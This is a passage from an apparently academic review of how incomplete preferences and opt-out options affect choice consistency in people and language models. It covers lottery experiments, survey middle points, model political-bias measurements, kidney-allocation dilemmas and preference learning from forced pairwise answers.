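Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran a third experiment in Alicante, with pairs of lotteries instead of headsets, and found no significant overall difference between the groups. People who declined at least once were more consistent than everyone else, but they also made fewer choices and were a self-selected group.

Dohmen and Gerasimou had no group that was forced to choose, but they cite three studies that found people more consistent when they could decline: the headset study, an experiment Gerasimou published in 2021, and, less directly, work by Nielsen and Rigotti. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Nielsen and Rigotti asked people to rank monetary gambles. About 40% expressed incomplete preferences, though infrequently, and forcing them to choose produced more inconsistencies and reversals. Incompleteness was about as common among people with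 precise beliefs about the odds as among people with vague ones, so Nielsen and Rigotti attribute it mainly to imprecise tastes.

Gerasimou is an author of two of the three studies, so there is little independent replication. Other economists have let people say they are unsure which option they prefer. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, that work has produced mixed results on whether imprecise preferences explain much of people's inconsistency. The human evidence is a little stronger than Moore and colleagues' finding for language models, which depended on how they scaled their scores, but it doesn't establish a general rule.

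Declining to choose doesn't always indicate incomplete preferences, either. Gerasimou (2018), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, distinguishes people who can't rank the options from people who find them all unattractive and people who face too many to compare. Overload probably wasn't why people declined to choose a headset, since the number of headsets offered had no detectable effect on how often they declined.

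### Middle options in surveys

A survey that asks how far people agree with a statement may offer a middle point, a way to skip the question, both or neither. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues wanted to measure the political leanings of language models, so they reviewed research on the middle point in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025). Raaijmakers and colleagues found in 2000 that adolescents chose the middle point both when they moderately agreed and when they were undecided. Others choose it to avoid revealing their view.

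In work on personality questionnaires, Goldberg (1981) identified four further reasons for a middle answer. The respondent may think that neither the statement nor its opposite fits, may lack information, may not understand the statement, or may find that the behaviour varies too much between situations. In the last case, the respondent has something definite to report, but a middle score hides it.

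Whether a middle option helps depends on the topic. Johns (2005) found that it made answers more valid on subjects where many people are neutral and less valid on polarising ones. Evaluators of language models therefore can't assume that a neutral option that works for questions about etiquette will also work for questions about abortion. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a middle option is no substitute for an option not to answer. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also recommend offering "I don't know" in surveys, and suggest letting people return to the question after thinking about it.

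Wachter and colleagues applied these lessons to six models. The models responded freely to 105 political statements, and a judge model sorted the responses into four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer", with no middle category. The judge put 92.6% of ChatGPT's responses and 55.0% of Llama 3.2 1B's under "prefer not to answer". For versions the researchers had trained towards a liberal or conservative position, the share was between 0.4% and 12.6%.

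They then analysed whether a model answered and, separately, which side it took. This keeps the non-committal answers in the analysis, but ChatGPT's political score is based on only about 820 of its 11,025 responses. They conclude that ChatGPT is far less biased than earlier studies claimed because it so often avoids taking a stance. But a model that rarely takes a side can still lean strongly one way when it does. The judge also had no middle category, so it probably had to label many balanced replies "prefer not to answer", which mixes neutrality with refusal.

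### Kidney patients and coin flips

The experiments described so far tested people and models on different questions. Dickerson and colleagues took their kidney dilemmas from earlier studies with human participants, which allows a direct comparison. The models rarely chose the coin flip and expressed indecision much less often than people did.

A related comparison used 14 dilemmas without a coin flip, in which the patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. Each model answered all 14 dilemmas 60 times. On average, 17.3% of people's responses went against the majority choice. Among the eight models with published figures, the share ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

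With the formula behind Libert and colleagues' decisiveness score, these shares also give bounds on an inconsistency rate, the chance that two responses picked at random differ. Averaged over the dilemmas, this rate must lie between 17.3% and 28.6% for people, and between 6.2% and 11.6% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Dickerson and colleagues contrast human variability with the models' determinism, but the human figure measures disagreement between different people, while each model's figure measures disagreement between runs of one system. The participants could have disagreed with each other even if each was certain of their own answer. A fair test of consistency would ask the same people twice. The models' low variation does matter if someone uses a single model to represent a population, because it hides reasonable disagreement.

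Choosing the coin flip doesn't always indicate indecision either. In an experiment by Cettolin and Riedl that Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe, half the participants chose more than once to let a random device pick between two bets. A follow-up suggested that about half of these participants were never willing to pay a small amount to use the device, while about a third always were. The people who would pay seem to want the random choice itself.

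The finding that models are less undecided than people also depends on the models and the dilemma. Dickerson and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas the newer models in Hosseini and colleagues' kidney study randomised more often than people did. Fine-tuning on a small set of human decisions made the models in Dickerson and colleagues' study express indecision more often, but they still didn't fully match people's pattern of uncertainty.

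### Learning from forced answers

Developers also train models on human choices, and forced answers can make that training data misleading. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si distinguish conflict from indifference. Someone who must choose between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers may be conflicted, with strong reasons for each option. If the choice is between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag, they are indifferent because they have hardly any reason to save either.

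Standard methods can't represent this difference. The Bradley–Terry model, which is the Rao–Kupper model with $\nu=1$, gives every option a score and predicts choices from the difference between two scores. If the landlord picks at random whenever he is torn between the family and the nurse, the model gives them equal scores. The nurse's extra five dollars then raise her score above the family's, and a program that follows the scores picks her every time, even though the landlord is still torn.

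Other habits distort the scores differently. Suppose the landlord always picks the family when he is torn, because that choice is easier to defend. Waiting time then scores higher than gratitude, and a family that has waited only a week may rank above the nurse, even though the landlord would clearly have chosen the nurse.

Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolve conflicts by following one priority, leaning to one side or choosing at random. The learned models lost a lot of accuracy on some measures and only a little on others. When the simulated people could report that they were undecided, the method needed considerably fewer questions to learn their preferences, even if the report didn't separate conflict from indifference. An undecided answer is informative because it places a case near the border between the two choices, while a forced answer shows only which one the person chose.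 The simulated people behave as the theory assumes, so the gain with real people may differ.

An opt-out doesn't resolve every apparent inconsistency. Suppose the landlord wants no more than five dogs in the building. Without hesitating, he approves five requests and rejects a sixth that is just like the others. An evaluator who saw only the fifth and sixth requests would record a contradiction. Flanigan and Si call a priority like the landlord's inseparable, because the answer in one case depends on the decisions in others. They show that a method that treats each comparison in isolation can misread or miss such priorities.
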